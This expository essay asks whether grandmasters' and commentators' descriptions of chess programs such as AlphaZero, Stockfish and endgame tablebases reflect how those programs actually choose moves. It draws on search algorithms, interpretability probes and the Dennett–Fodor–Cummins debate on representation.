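# Do human descriptions of a machine's strategy show how it decides?

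## How game-playing programs choose moves, and what a description of them can claim

Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since soon after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. People who comment on these programs' games mostly use the words they use for human players, saying that a program attacks, protects its king or is careless with pawns. An account of a program's play in terms such as "king safety" or "threat" is a concept description. Commentators, coaches and the programs' own developers routinely rely on concept descriptions, but it is unclear how much these reveal about how a program chooses its moves. Philosophers have debated this, and researchers have recently begun to investigate it by looking inside the programs.

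Many of the best-known descriptions concern AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and random play, improved by playing against itself, and then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 of a thousand games and losing six. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, wrote that AlphaZero "prioritizes piece activity over material". Material is the total value of a side's pieces on the scale taught to beginners (a pawn is worth 1, a rook 5, a queen 9), and active pieces can reach many useful squares. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), quotes a similar description by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler. He and his co-author Natasha Regan had studied thousands of the program's games, and he found that it kept its own pieces mobile, restricted the opponent's, and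 gave up material early for gains much later.

Kasparov's sentence could describe AlphaZero's games or how the program decides. As a description of the games, it is true if AlphaZero gave up pawns for mobile pieces more often than other strong players do in similar positions. The stronger reading is that the program contains one number for activity and another for material, and that the number for activity carries more weight in the choice of move. Kasparov probably meant only to describe the games, since he offers the sentence as his own observation and writes earlier in the same article that machines do not generate moves as humans do. But readers can easily take it in the stronger sense, and to see whether that sense could apply, they need to know how these programs choose a move.

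### Handcrafted evaluation with search

For decades the strongest chess programs had two main parts, an evaluation and a search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe both parts for Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played. The evaluation turns a position s into a single number. Programmers write down a list of features φᵢ(s), among them material, mobility, pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Each feature has a weight wᵢ, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum

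v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Terms that chess players use appear in Stockfish's code. A University of Vermont course page reproduces the program's middlegame evaluation, a running total with lines for mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and the king. Most of these lines add White's score and subtract Black's.

In a program of this type, "king safety" is a calculation that anyone can read. Chess Programming Wiki's *King Safety* describes a simple version. The program adds up the value of the enemy's attacks on squares near the king and multiplies the total by a percentage that rises with the number of attacking pieces: 0 for one, 50 for two, 75 for three, and so on up to 99 for seven. Attacks worth 80 points therefore lower the defender's score by 0 points if a single piece makes them all, 40 if two pieces share them, and 60 if three do. The percentages reflect players' experience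 that a lone piece seldom gives mate.

Stockfish chooses a move by searching. It builds a tree of possible continuations, evaluates the positions at the far ends, and works backwards by the minimax rule, keeping the highest number on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the result. Because the weighted sum is reliable only in quiet positions, a smaller search plays out any pending captures and checks before evaluating a position. In the 2017 match, Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second.

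All this holds for Stockfish up to version 11. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network that computes the evaluation from basic inputs and passes it to the same alpha-beta search. In the developers' tests, the network added more than 80 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. A lead of 200 points on that scale means winning about three games in four. Stockfish 12 used the network by default and kept the handcrafted evaluation as an alternative, which Stockfish 16.1 removed.

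### A learned network with tree search

AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 grids, each the size of the board, which record where every type of piece stands now and where it stood in the previous seven positions, together with castling rights, repetitions and move counts. The input includes no list of features such as piece values or counts of attacked squares. The network passes the numbers in the grids through many layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer for a given input are its activations. The network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win.

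DeepMind trained the network on 44 million games that the program played against itself. Training adjusts the network so as to make the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

as small as possible, apart from a further term that discourages large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game and v the value that the network gave the position, while π is the set of probabilities that the search assigned to the moves and p is the network's policy. So the value learns to forecast how games end, and the policy learns to forecast what the search will choose. Nothing in the formula rewards activity, material or a safe king as such. If the network keeps track of them, it does so because they helped with the forecasts.

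To choose a move in a game, AlphaZero combines the network with a tree search, which examines possible continuations one at a time. Each pass starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step on the way the program needs a rule for which move to follow. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, part of the documentation of Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0 for short), an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero's method, gives the rule in full. Follow the move with the highest

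Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average of all the values that the search has so far found beneath the move, from the point of view of the side that is choosing.
- P is the probability that the policy gave the move.
- N is the number of visits so far to the position in which the choice arises, and n is the number of those visits that went on to this particular move.
- c is a constant that the programmers set. A larger c sends more visits to moves that the search has hardly explored.

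Q draws the search towards moves that have turned out well. The other term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high policy and shrinks with each visit. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the program updates Q and the visit counts along the whole path. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaZero's search averages the values of the positions it examines, whereas Stockfish's uses minimax. Suppose the search has looked once at each of ten replies to a sacrifice. Nine replies give a value of 0.40 and the tenth, a refutation, gives −0.50. Minimax scores the sacrifice at −0.50, because the opponent will pick the refutation. AlphaZero's average is 0.31, and it falls only as the search revisits the tenth reply. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's occasional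 large errors tend to cancel in an average, while minimax passes the largest error up to the root of the tree. A commentator's remark that "it saw the sacrifice fails" therefore describes a single comparison in Stockfish but a gradual fall in an average in AlphaZero.

### Two moves and forty visits

An invented example shows what the network and the search each contribute under this rule. A position has two moves worth considering, and c is 1.5. Move A has a policy of 0.60, and every visit beneath it returns a value of 0.10. Move B has a policy of 0.05, but every visit beneath it returns 0.40. The network therefore rates B as an unlikely move but rates the positions that follow it as much better. An untried move has no average yet, so AlphaZero counts its Q as 0. N starts at 1 because the network's evaluation of the position itself counts as a visit.

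| Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.075 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 0.736 | 0.106 | A |
| 16 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.309 | A |
| 17 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.318 | B |
| 17 | 1 | 0.318 | 0.563 | B |
| 17 | 22 | 0.416 | 0.421 | B |

The first 17 visits all go to A because the policy favors it. A's bonus shrinks with each visit while B's grows with √N, and the search then tries B for the first time. The value of 0.40 enters B's average, and B receives 23 visits in a row before A gets another. If the program has to move after 30 visits, it plays A, which leads by 17 to 13. After 40 visits, it plays B, which leads by 23 to 17. With 800 visits, the number DeepMind used for each move in training, about nine in ten go to B.

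The programmers also choose how to value untried moves, and this can change which move the program plays. According to Lc0, Leela starts from the average value of the parent position, not from 0, and subtracts an amount that depends on how much of the policy the search has already explored. If this gave B a value of −0.10, the search would not try B until A had 25 visits, and after 40 visits A would still lead by 25 to 15. With the same network and the same number of visits, the program would play A instead of B.

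The network and the search together determine the move. The policy gives A twelve times the probability of B, but B has the higher value. The program plays A after 30 visits and B after 40, so neither the policy nor the values alone would predict both moves.

### A network without search

A program can also play without search by choosing the move with the highest policy. In the invented case this player always chooses A. Such players are weaker than the full program but still strong. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tested AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero, and measured its Elo rating at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The rating without search was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*,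 Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran one of Leela's policy networks without search on the chess server Lichess, where it reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300, depending on the time limit.

Much of the research on the insides of chess programs studies these bare networks. Sandmann and colleagues state that their main claims are about the policy network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, likewise looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, and they used only the policy to study how its choice of moves changed during training. This is reasonable, since the learning happened in the network. But a finding about how the network ranks moves applies to the full program only to the extent that the search preserves that ranking.

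### Four claims that a description can make

Someone who says "AlphaZero values king safety" might mean any of four things, ordered here from the weakest claim to the strongest.

- The description *fits the play* if it predicts or summarises the moves.
- The concept is *decodable* if a simple rule can compute its value from the network's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model that they train to predict the concept from those numbers.
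- The concept is *used* if changing the network's encoding of it changes the move in the way the description implies. The test is an intervention: researchers alter activations or connections inside the network and measure what happens to its output.
- The description *states the procedure* if it names the steps by which the program computes the move.

A description can fit a program's play even if the program does not represent the concept in the description. A chess program that counted only material and searched very deeply would usually keep pawns in front of its king, because its search would show that moving them away soon loses a rook or a queen. "It looks after its king" would predict many of its moves, but no number in the program would represent king safety. The prediction would fail where exposing the king loses no material within the depth of the search, and the description does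 not indicate where that happens.

Suppose next that the program is a network and that a probe recovers king safety from its activations with good accuracy. The network may still choose its moves without using king safety. King safety correlates with many other things, such as how many pieces are left, where the pawns stand and whether the king has castled, and a network that tracks those for other purposes will carry enough information for the probe to recover king safety. McGrath and colleagues write that their probes can measure only a correlation between human concepts and the network's representation, "and not causation in any forms".

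An intervention can close that gap. Suppose researchers find the encoding of danger to the king, turn it up, and see the network's probability for a reckless pawn advance fall by half. This would show that the network uses the concept, but not how it computed the danger, what else it weighed against it, or what effect the change has later. If the pawn advance is move A in the invented case, its policy probability drops from 0.60 to 0.30. With 30 visits, the program now plays B instead of A. With 800 visits, it plays B both before and after the intervention. Whether the *program* uses the concept in that position therefore depends on how long it searches. Something similar can happen inside a single pass of the network. Sandmann and colleagues report positions in which Leela's look-ahead, which computes with future moves without external search, finds the right move and has a causal effect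 on the output, but the network's last layers override it.

Researchers who study explanations of neural networks also distinguish faithful explanations, which report what produced a decision, from merely plausible ones, which sound right to a person who knows the subject. McGrath and colleagues, for example, separate explanations that reflect a model's computation from "some alternative rationalisation". Plausible explanations are easy to come up with in chess, because a grandmaster can find a sensible reason for nearly any strong move, whatever produced it. A faithful explanation may still be quite incomplete. "The search gave this move the most visits" is faithful for every move that AlphaZero plays, but it doesn't help anyone understand the game.

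### Where a description can state part of the procedure

Stockfish with its handcrafted evaluation is the easy case. The description "It subtracts points when enemy pieces bear on its king" is literally true of that program, since the code subtracts such points at every position it evaluates. The program would print the figure in a table on request. A TalkChess forum user posted one of these tables in the thread *uci eval command*, and its king safety row shows White losing 0.71 of a pawn on the middlegame scale and nothing on the endgame scale.

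Even here, the description covers only part of how the program chooses a move. The user who posted the table was puzzled because its rows totaled −4.62 and −5.27, while Stockfish evaluated the position at 0.07. A further step that the table did not list turned the terms into the final evaluation. The search then applies the evaluation to positions at the end of long lines of moves, so the king-safety term measures how safe the king is there, not on the current board. That term can therefore lead the program to choose a move that looks reckless, because the king is safe ten moves later.

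Reading the names of the terms is not quite enough either. Stockfish's programmers wanted the penalty from one king-safety term, kingDanger, to grow quickly in the middlegame and more slowly in the endgame, so they made it quadratic in the middlegame and linear in the endgame. NextChessMove's *Raise kingDanger threshold and adjust constant term #2087*, a note on a change to the code, describes an unintended consequence. A quadratic curve starts out below a straight line, so the endgame penalty was larger than the middlegame penalty for every danger value under 256. The description "Stockfish penalizes king danger mainly in the middlegame" matched what the programmers wanted, but it was false of the program when the danger was mild. With handcrafted code, at least, a programmer can settle this kind of disagreement by calculating both penalties.

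Recent versions of Stockfish have no such line to look up, but they still contain human concepts. Stockfish 18 added "Threat Inputs" to its network, features that mark which pieces are under threat, and the developers credit them with more accurate evaluations. Because people put the concept of a threat into the network, a probe would find it at once. The gain in accuracy is some evidence that the network uses it. How the network uses it is unclear, because the weights come from training and the release notes give no rule for them. In Stockfish 19, the developers dropped some of the threat features as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns, and the program became stronger again. "Redundant" may only mean that other inputs carried the same information, which is hard to tell from outside. King safety is now hard to study for the same reason, since the penalty for an exposed king was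 written in version 11's source code but is only a hypothesis about the trained network in version 19.

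## Descriptions that fit the play though nothing in the program states them

Philosophers were arguing about what people can claim when they describe a chess program long before AlphaZero. Their best-known example comes from Daniel Dennett, whose 1977 essay *A Cure for the Common Code?* recalls a talk with the designer of a chess program. The designer complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. A queen is worth more than the pieces that chase it, so it has to retreat, and the opponent brings a new piece into play with each attack. Yet according to Dennett, nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

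Dennett was reviewing a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that to believe something is to have a sentence-like representation of it in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes thinking, on this view, as a causal sequence of such representations. Dennett meant the chess program as a counterexample to Fodor's view.

1. The remark about the queen predicts the program's play.
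2. The program contains many explicit representations, but none of them means that the queen should come out early.
3. The early queen moves result from the normal working of parts that the programmer wrote for other purposes.
4. So a person can rightly say that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program has that content.

The conclusion follows only if we assume that a description is correct when it predicts well enough. Otherwise, the premises show only that the remark fits the play. Dennett defended this assumption in later work, but the claim that such a tendency can arise by accident is easier to check, and a very small program is enough to test it.

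### An early queen move from a count of moves

Suppose a chess program scores a position as White's material minus Black's, plus 0.1 for each move White has and minus 0.1 for each move Black has. It looks one move ahead and plays the move with the highest score. The program is playing White, and each side has opened by moving its king's pawn two squares. The table shows the scores of eight moves it could play next, counting White's available moves as if White could move again immediately. Material is equal after each of them.

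| White's move | White's next moves | Black's next moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 26 | +1.3 |
| Queen to g4 | 39 | 29 | +1.0 |
| Queen to f3 | 38 | 29 | +0.9 |
| Pawn to d4 | 38 | 30 | +0.8 |
| Bishop to b5 | 33 | 26 | +0.7 |
| Bishop to c4 | 33 | 29 | +0.4 |
| Knight to c3 | 31 | 29 | +0.2 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 29 | −0.2 |

The program plays its queen to h5, a move familiar from beginners' games. Masters usually choose the knight move at the bottom of the table. The queen has four moves on its starting square and thirteen on h5. There it also pins a pawn that shields Black's king and blocks another, leaving Black three fewer legal moves. Black can then defend the attacked center pawn with one knight and attack the queen with the other.

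No line of this program refers to an early stage of the game, and the queen appears only as a piece with a value and some legal moves. The programmer probably added the bonus for legal moves to get the pieces into play, which is a sound aim. Changing how the program counts moves would fix the behavior described as "it thinks it should get its queen out early". If the programmer stopped counting queen moves for both sides, the queen move to h5 would drop to +0.4, behind the bishop move to b5 at +0.7 and the pawn move to d4 at +0.6.

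The remark is also slightly misleading about when the program will bring its queen out. The evaluation doesn't restrict the bonus to the opening, so the program will also favour moving the queen towards open squares on move thirty, when that may be a good idea. In an opening where its own pawns block the queen, the program will leave the queen where it is. Someone who took the remark as a statement of the procedure would get both cases wrong.

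### Information without a representation

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that searching a program's code for a rule about the queen may not be enough, because a program also builds representations while it runs. He imagines a rule that, in certain circumstances, sets the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, the running program will form the goal "deploy the queen", though the rule never mentions the queen. Dennett's example would fail if the program formed this goal, so Cummins assumes that it never does and asks how the information could still be in the system.

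A chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early could come from the order in which it does things. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits may check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. It then needs no record that the power is fine, since it couldn't have reached the capacitors otherwise. A chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move. This order can still bring the queen out early. If the programmer had the middlegame in mind and made aggression a large part of what counts as acceptable, few opening moves by the other pieces will pass, and the program will turn to the queen almost at once.

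The information could also lie partly outside the program. Cummins compares this case to directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections. The directions alone don't reveal the address, but a driver who follows them from the right starting point will arrive. Similarly, a chess program might fight for the center with poor tactics that good opponents have learned to punish, until only the queen can protect its knights. Its opponents then draw its queen out early in game after game. Cummins says that the goal here belongs to the opponent, and that "it thinks it should" is misleading.

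His remaining case is a program that does contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the program believes the queen should come out early, though the programmer does. The program executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. It does represent the position on the board, which it stores and consults. Cummins holds that a belief must be available in the same way, as a premise for reasoning, and open to revision in light of evidence.

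If the code contains that instruction, "it follows a rule to bring out its queen early" correctly describes part of the procedure, while "it thinks it should" is false by Cummins's standard. So a description can be right about how a program decides but wrong about whether it has beliefs. The programs in Cummins's cases would also play differently. One with the instruction will bring its queen out against anyone, but one whose opponents force the queen out will keep it at home against a beginner who doesn't know how to punish its tactics. A commentator who had seen only the second program's games against strong players would have no reason to suspect the difference.

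Dennett later introduced the term "tacit" for abilities that a system has without storing any rule for them. Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* that Dennett distinguished tacit representations from explicit ones, which a system stores and uses, and from implicit ones, which follow logically from what it stores. Dennett's example of a tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which answers 2 + 2 correctly without looking up a rule of arithmetic. Engineers built its circuits so that the results conform to arithmetic. Spitzer takes a tacit representation to be whatever structure disposes a system to behave in this way.

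Some philosophers would refuse to call this representation. Spitzer answers with two conditions from Fred Dretske. A representation must carry information about something, and carrying that information must be its function. The calculator's circuits meet both conditions, since engineers designed them to do arithmetic. The move-counting program seems to fail the second. Nobody wrote its evaluation to bring out the queen, and a programmer who noticed the habit would probably remove it. A trained network is less clear-cut. Training strengthens whatever improves the network's forecasts, so a habit that helped it forecast results might have acquired a function without anyone designing it.

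### Prediction and real patterns

Dennett defends the designer's remark by appealing to what he calls the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess program treats it as an agent with goals and beliefs, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. One alternative is to predict from the program's design, as with the table of scores. Another is to trace the physical effects of an input through the whole machine, which Dennett says in *Intentional Systems* would work in principle but be pointlessly laborious. The intentional stance takes much less work but is less precise. Dennett estimates that in chess it usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves, leaving three candidates out of thirty.

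In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives the fullest defense of the assumption that prediction can make a description true. He considers a picture of 900 black and white dots, made by printing alternating blocks of ten black and ten white and then adding random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the picture as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer if there are few exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. With enough errors, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the description saves, and by this test no pattern remains.

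This standard can be applied to the queen. Suppose someone records for a thousand of the rival program's games whether the queen moved in the first five moves. A plain list of yes and no takes 1,000 bits. If the answer is yes in 900 of the games, an efficient code needs on average

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

per game, or about 470 bits in all, plus a few to state the rule. If the queen had come out in only half the games, the remark would save nothing. Compression thus gives an exact sense to the claim that a description fits the play, and the designer's remark could pass the test whatever the program looked like inside.

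Rival descriptions can pass this test too. Dennett imagines two observers who use different patterns to bet on the same person's behavior. Each allows for some rate of error, and both make money, though they disagree about particular cases. He holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found the person's real beliefs. "It gets its queen out early" and "it puts its queen where it has the most squares" could be rivals in this sense, since both would shorten a record of the move-counting program's games. But in this case there does seem to be a further fact, because anyone who reads the code will see that the second description is much closer to the calculation. Dennett would answer that this person has left the intentional stance and now predicts from the program's design, which is more accurate but takes more work. Whether a good explanation has to describe the design is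 a separate dispute.

The amount of calculation saved matters to Dennett's case. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule, one could in principle build a computer that plays chess. A self-reproducing pattern containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realized that the cells were playing chess could instead look for White's best move and often predict the outcome correctly. Dennett thinks it would be perverse to deny that this second person had discovered something about the grid.

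### Fodor's reply

Dennett reports that Fodor did not think compression was enough to make beliefs real. Fodor also required the pattern that people see in behavior to exist, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. On this view, observers see that inner pattern with noise added by slips, distractions and errors of observation. Dennett replies that order in behavior can also emerge from a great many small processes, none of which contains it. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. The table of scores is a modest example, since many small counts add up to give the queen moves the highest scores.

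In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor also answered the chess example more directly. He granted that a system can follow rules that it doesn't represent. But he argued that it has to explicitly represent the thoughts that take part in its reasoning, because those thoughts can cause further thoughts and actions only if something in the system carries their content.

In this reply, Fodor concedes that the designer's remark predicts the play and that no part of the program states it. He disputes the inference from this to a belief that causes the moves. He seems to be right about the move-counting program. A comparison of totals causes each queen move, and no thought about early queens takes part in it. Dennett has a looser idea of causes. He points out that a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that its meaning predicts this better than its color or lettering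 does. For him, a difference that people can test by varying things in this way is enough for causation. By that measure, the queen habit causes lost games, because opponents exploit it. It is much harder to see how the habit could cause the queen moves themselves, since it consists of them.

So Fodor's objection leaves the weakest of the four claims standing and blocks a quick route to the stronger ones.

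### Perfect play from a table

A defender of Fodor might still suspect that the rival program had some goal concerning its queen that Dennett and the designer overlooked. Endgame tablebases are a cleaner test, because every step in how they choose a move can be inspected. A tablebase covers all positions with a particular small set of pieces. To build one, a computer starts from the positions that are already checkmate and works backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and those left over are draws. It also records the number of steps, which gives the length of each win. To play, the program looks up the current position in the table and chooses the best move.

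Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built such a table in the 1970s for king and queen against king and rook, with about four million entries. The side with the queen wins from nearly all positions, and masters could ordinarily count on winning against a human defender. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to beat the table's defense. Neither could win, despite many attempts. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defense, but neither the program nor Thompson could supply any. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, recounts the episode from a report by the AI researcher Donald Michie.

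A commentator could still have described those games in the usual way, saying that the defender keeps the rook at a distance or that White must drive the king to the edge. Such descriptions may predict many of the moves, even though the lookup uses no plan or idea. The example holds even if the program has explicit representations. Spitzer says of a calculator that worked from a table that its entries would be explicit representations, because the calculator would use them. By the same reasoning, Thompson's table holds millions of explicit representations, but they represent only the right move in each position, not a reason for it.

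The apparent plan comes from the rules of chess. A king and queen can checkmate a lone king only at the edge of the board, so strong play tends to push the king there whether or not the player aims to. This resembles Cummins's driving directions, where the landscape supplies what the instructions leave out. Describing the play as a plan can also fail here in a way it wouldn't with a person, because when two moves win equally fast, the table gives no reason to choose the one that continues what came before. The program may pick whichever it finds first, and to a spectator it will look as if White has suddenly changed plans.

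### The human window

Michie was troubled that the program in the Toronto games had, in his phrase, "no conceptual interface". He compared its lookup table with a program that stores only the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end. A person can easily understand that program but could never carry it out, because the search is far too long. Anyone could use a printed copy of the table, like a telephone directory, but the entries don't include the reasons a move is good. Michie used the term "human window" for the region between these extremes, where a person can both understand a program and carry it out.

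Van Emden and Vellino describe two ways to simplify a program that plays queen against rook. One starts from the table, collects all the positions that call for the same move, and looks for features that distinguish them, so that a short rule can replace thousands of entries. The other starts from the full search and has a chess expert divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as reaching a position from which the rest is easier. The program then needs only a short search within each stage. The sentence "it is trying to drive the king to the edge" could state part of such a program's procedure, because the program would contain that goal and search for ways to reach it. The same sentence said of Thompson's table would at most fit the play, even if the two programs made exactly the same moves.

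Michie had practical reasons for caring about this difference. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to step in when something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working properly, and once they learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Michie saw chess endings as a safe way to study how to build programs that people could supervise.

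The ending with two bishops against a knight was a harder test. Textbooks had generally treated it as a draw since 1851, when Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive setup near the corner that seemed to hold. In 1983, Thompson's computer found that the bishops win from most positions, though the win can take as many as 66 moves. Michie and Ivan Bratko, a fellow AI researcher, worked with John Roycroft, a specialist in endgame studies, to see whether people could draw teachable concepts from the new database. With queen against rook, they could have started from ideas that masters already used, but here the accepted idea was wrong, and the database gave only correct moves and the length of each win. Any concept that helped a player to win would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but the program still wouldn't use it to look up its moves.

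Tablebases prove that flawless play can look planned without any plan behind it. They are weaker evidence about programs that play the whole game, which has an estimated 10⁵⁰ legal positions, far too many for any table. Van Emden and Vellino argue that when memory and computing time both cost money, the cheapest program for such a task is somewhere between a table and a full search, because rules and goals that cover many positions reduce the need for both memory and computing time. If they are right, there is an economic reason for a strong chess program to contain something like concepts. AlphaZero's network must also rely on features that many positions share, since it evaluates positions that never occurred in its training games. But a feature can save memory without matching any term a chess player would use.

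## What can be learned from watching the play

Even if a strong chess program must contain features that cover many positions, those features may not match the terms that players use. Most people who investigate this start with the games. *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) describes AlphaZero's style at book length. DeepMind gave Sadler and Regan unpublished games and AlphaZero's own evaluations, ran test games and test positions for them, and let them interview the developers. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this work because DeepMind refused to share the code, as the London Review of Books complained in its review.

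### A grandmaster's account of AlphaZero's style

Sadler grouped the games under seven themes: outposts (squares from which the opponent can't easily drive a piece away), piece activity, the advance of the rook's pawn, control of squares of one color, sacrifices, castling on opposite sides, and defense. He annotated games for each theme and sometimes added a similar human game.

Several of the book's statements are about how often something happens, so anyone with enough games could test them by counting.

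| Statement about AlphaZero | What to count |
|---|---|
| It often plants its rook's pawn close to the opposing king | Games in which that pawn reaches the sixth rank on the king's side of the board |
| It restricts the opposing king | Squares the king can move to, turn by turn |
| It sacrifices material for a long-term advantage | Sacrifices that win nothing back within, say, ten moves, and the results of those games |
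| It is fond of positions with opposite-colored bishops | How often it enters them when an equally good move would avoid them |

The counts would mean little without a comparison to other strong players. One of the book's human parallels is a 2007 game in which the teenage Magnus Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn against Vasily Ivanchuk, in an opening where AlphaZero tends to do the same. If the push is simply a good move in that opening, many strong players will make it, and we can learn little about AlphaZero in particular from a high count.

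Part of a pattern in a machine's play may also come from its opponent, as with Cummins's program whose opponents draw out its queen. The games in the book come mainly from matches against Stockfish 8. In one of them, Black's queen ends up in the corner with a single legal move, which the book gives as an example of AlphaZero making an opposing queen passive. But Stockfish moved its queen there itself, and Sadler's engines chose the same retreat after six hours of analysis.

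Sadler describes moves he didn't expect. In one endgame he thought AlphaZero would exchange a bishop for a knight and play against a weak pawn. Instead it gave up an advanced pawn that he had considered one of its best assets, and used its other pawns to shut in White's king. In another game he expected it to line up its pieces on the open files near the enemy king, but it opened the center. In both games he worked out the plan after seeing the moves. A description made this way may well be right, but it can't be tested on the same games.

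For one move in the second of these games, the book prints AlphaZero's search tree after 64 positions. The policy favored a bishop move, at 30 percent, but that move's value was only 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, 17th of the 19 moves shown. A central pawn advance had a policy probability of 10 percent and the highest value, 0.87, though the search had visited it only about five times. Sadler explains that in this phase AlphaZero was forcing open the center to free its bishops for an attack. The pawn advance fits that explanation well, but the tree contains only moves, probabilities, values and visits. It doesn't record goals, so nobody could learn from it whether the bishops had anything to do with the pawn advance's high value.

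Sadler and Regan accept that they cannot know exactly how AlphaZero thinks. David Silver, who led the project, told them that the network could in principle have learned a feature such as an open file with doubled pawns, or might represent positions in a way that people would find hard to interpret. So their book's descriptions are well-informed claims that fit the play, and the developers could offer nothing stronger at the time.

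### Defining an attack precisely enough to count

Some of the book's themes are harder to count than a pawn's advance. Commentators usually agree that a game contains a king attack, but seldom say which move it begins on. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, tried to make three concepts measurable: king attack, positional sacrifice and space domination. They scored each position on seven scales, including material, mobility and pressure on enemy pieces, and defined each concept as a region in the space formed by those scales. A player counts as pursuing a king attack if the game stays in the king-attack region for several moves and heads towards its center.

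Banaee and Lowry checked the method on two annotated master games. In Mikhail Tal's 1962 win over Hans-Joachim Hecht, the game entered the king-attack region after move 15 and stayed there for three moves, which agrees with the annotators. Two games are very little evidence, and they set the boundaries of the regions by hand. They also describe a king attack as having low vulnerability in one passage and high vulnerability in another. They may only be scaling the measure differently, but anyone writing a program to count attacks would need to know which they meant.

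### A rook move with no plan behind it

People seldom compare observers' interpretations of a machine's play with a record of what the machine did, but they can do so roughly for Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov. In the first game, Kasparov had two pawns side by side on the sixth rank, each two steps from becoming a queen. On move 44, Deep Blue moved a rook from the middle of the board to White's back rank, where it did almost nothing to stop the pawns, and the game ended one move later.

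Kasparov won the first game against Deep Blue, but one of the computer's moves seems to have troubled him. Andy Boyd, in a broadcast from the University of Houston, cites the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took such counterintuitive play for "a sign of superior intelligence". Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, later said in a program carried by UALR Public Radio (2014) that the computer had been calculating a move to prolong the game as much as possible, then switched to a completely different one at the last second. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* describes a glitch that kept the computer from selecting a move it had analyzed, so it made a random one instead. IBM fixed the bug before the second game.

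These accounts differ on whether the move was random, and they rely largely on what the designers said afterwards. IBM released the detailed logs only after it had dismantled the machine. It is also uncertain how much the move affected Kasparov's later play. But every account from the designers' side rules out a deep plan.

The reading failed because it could fit any move, a problem that has little to do with computers. If an observer believes that a machine calculates far beyond human reach, a good move confirms the belief and a bad one can be put down to something the observer has missed. So the move that occurred doesn't support the reading. The reading also concerned a single move, whereas Sadler's claim about rook's pawns could be proved wrong over a hundred games. In Dennett's terms, Sadler's claim could also shorten a record of those games, which "It saw something we didn't" does not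 do.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, looked almost as odd to spectators. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players usually go at that stage. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) cites the AlphaGo team's estimate that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned from expert games, so its policy started out predicting what a strong human would play.

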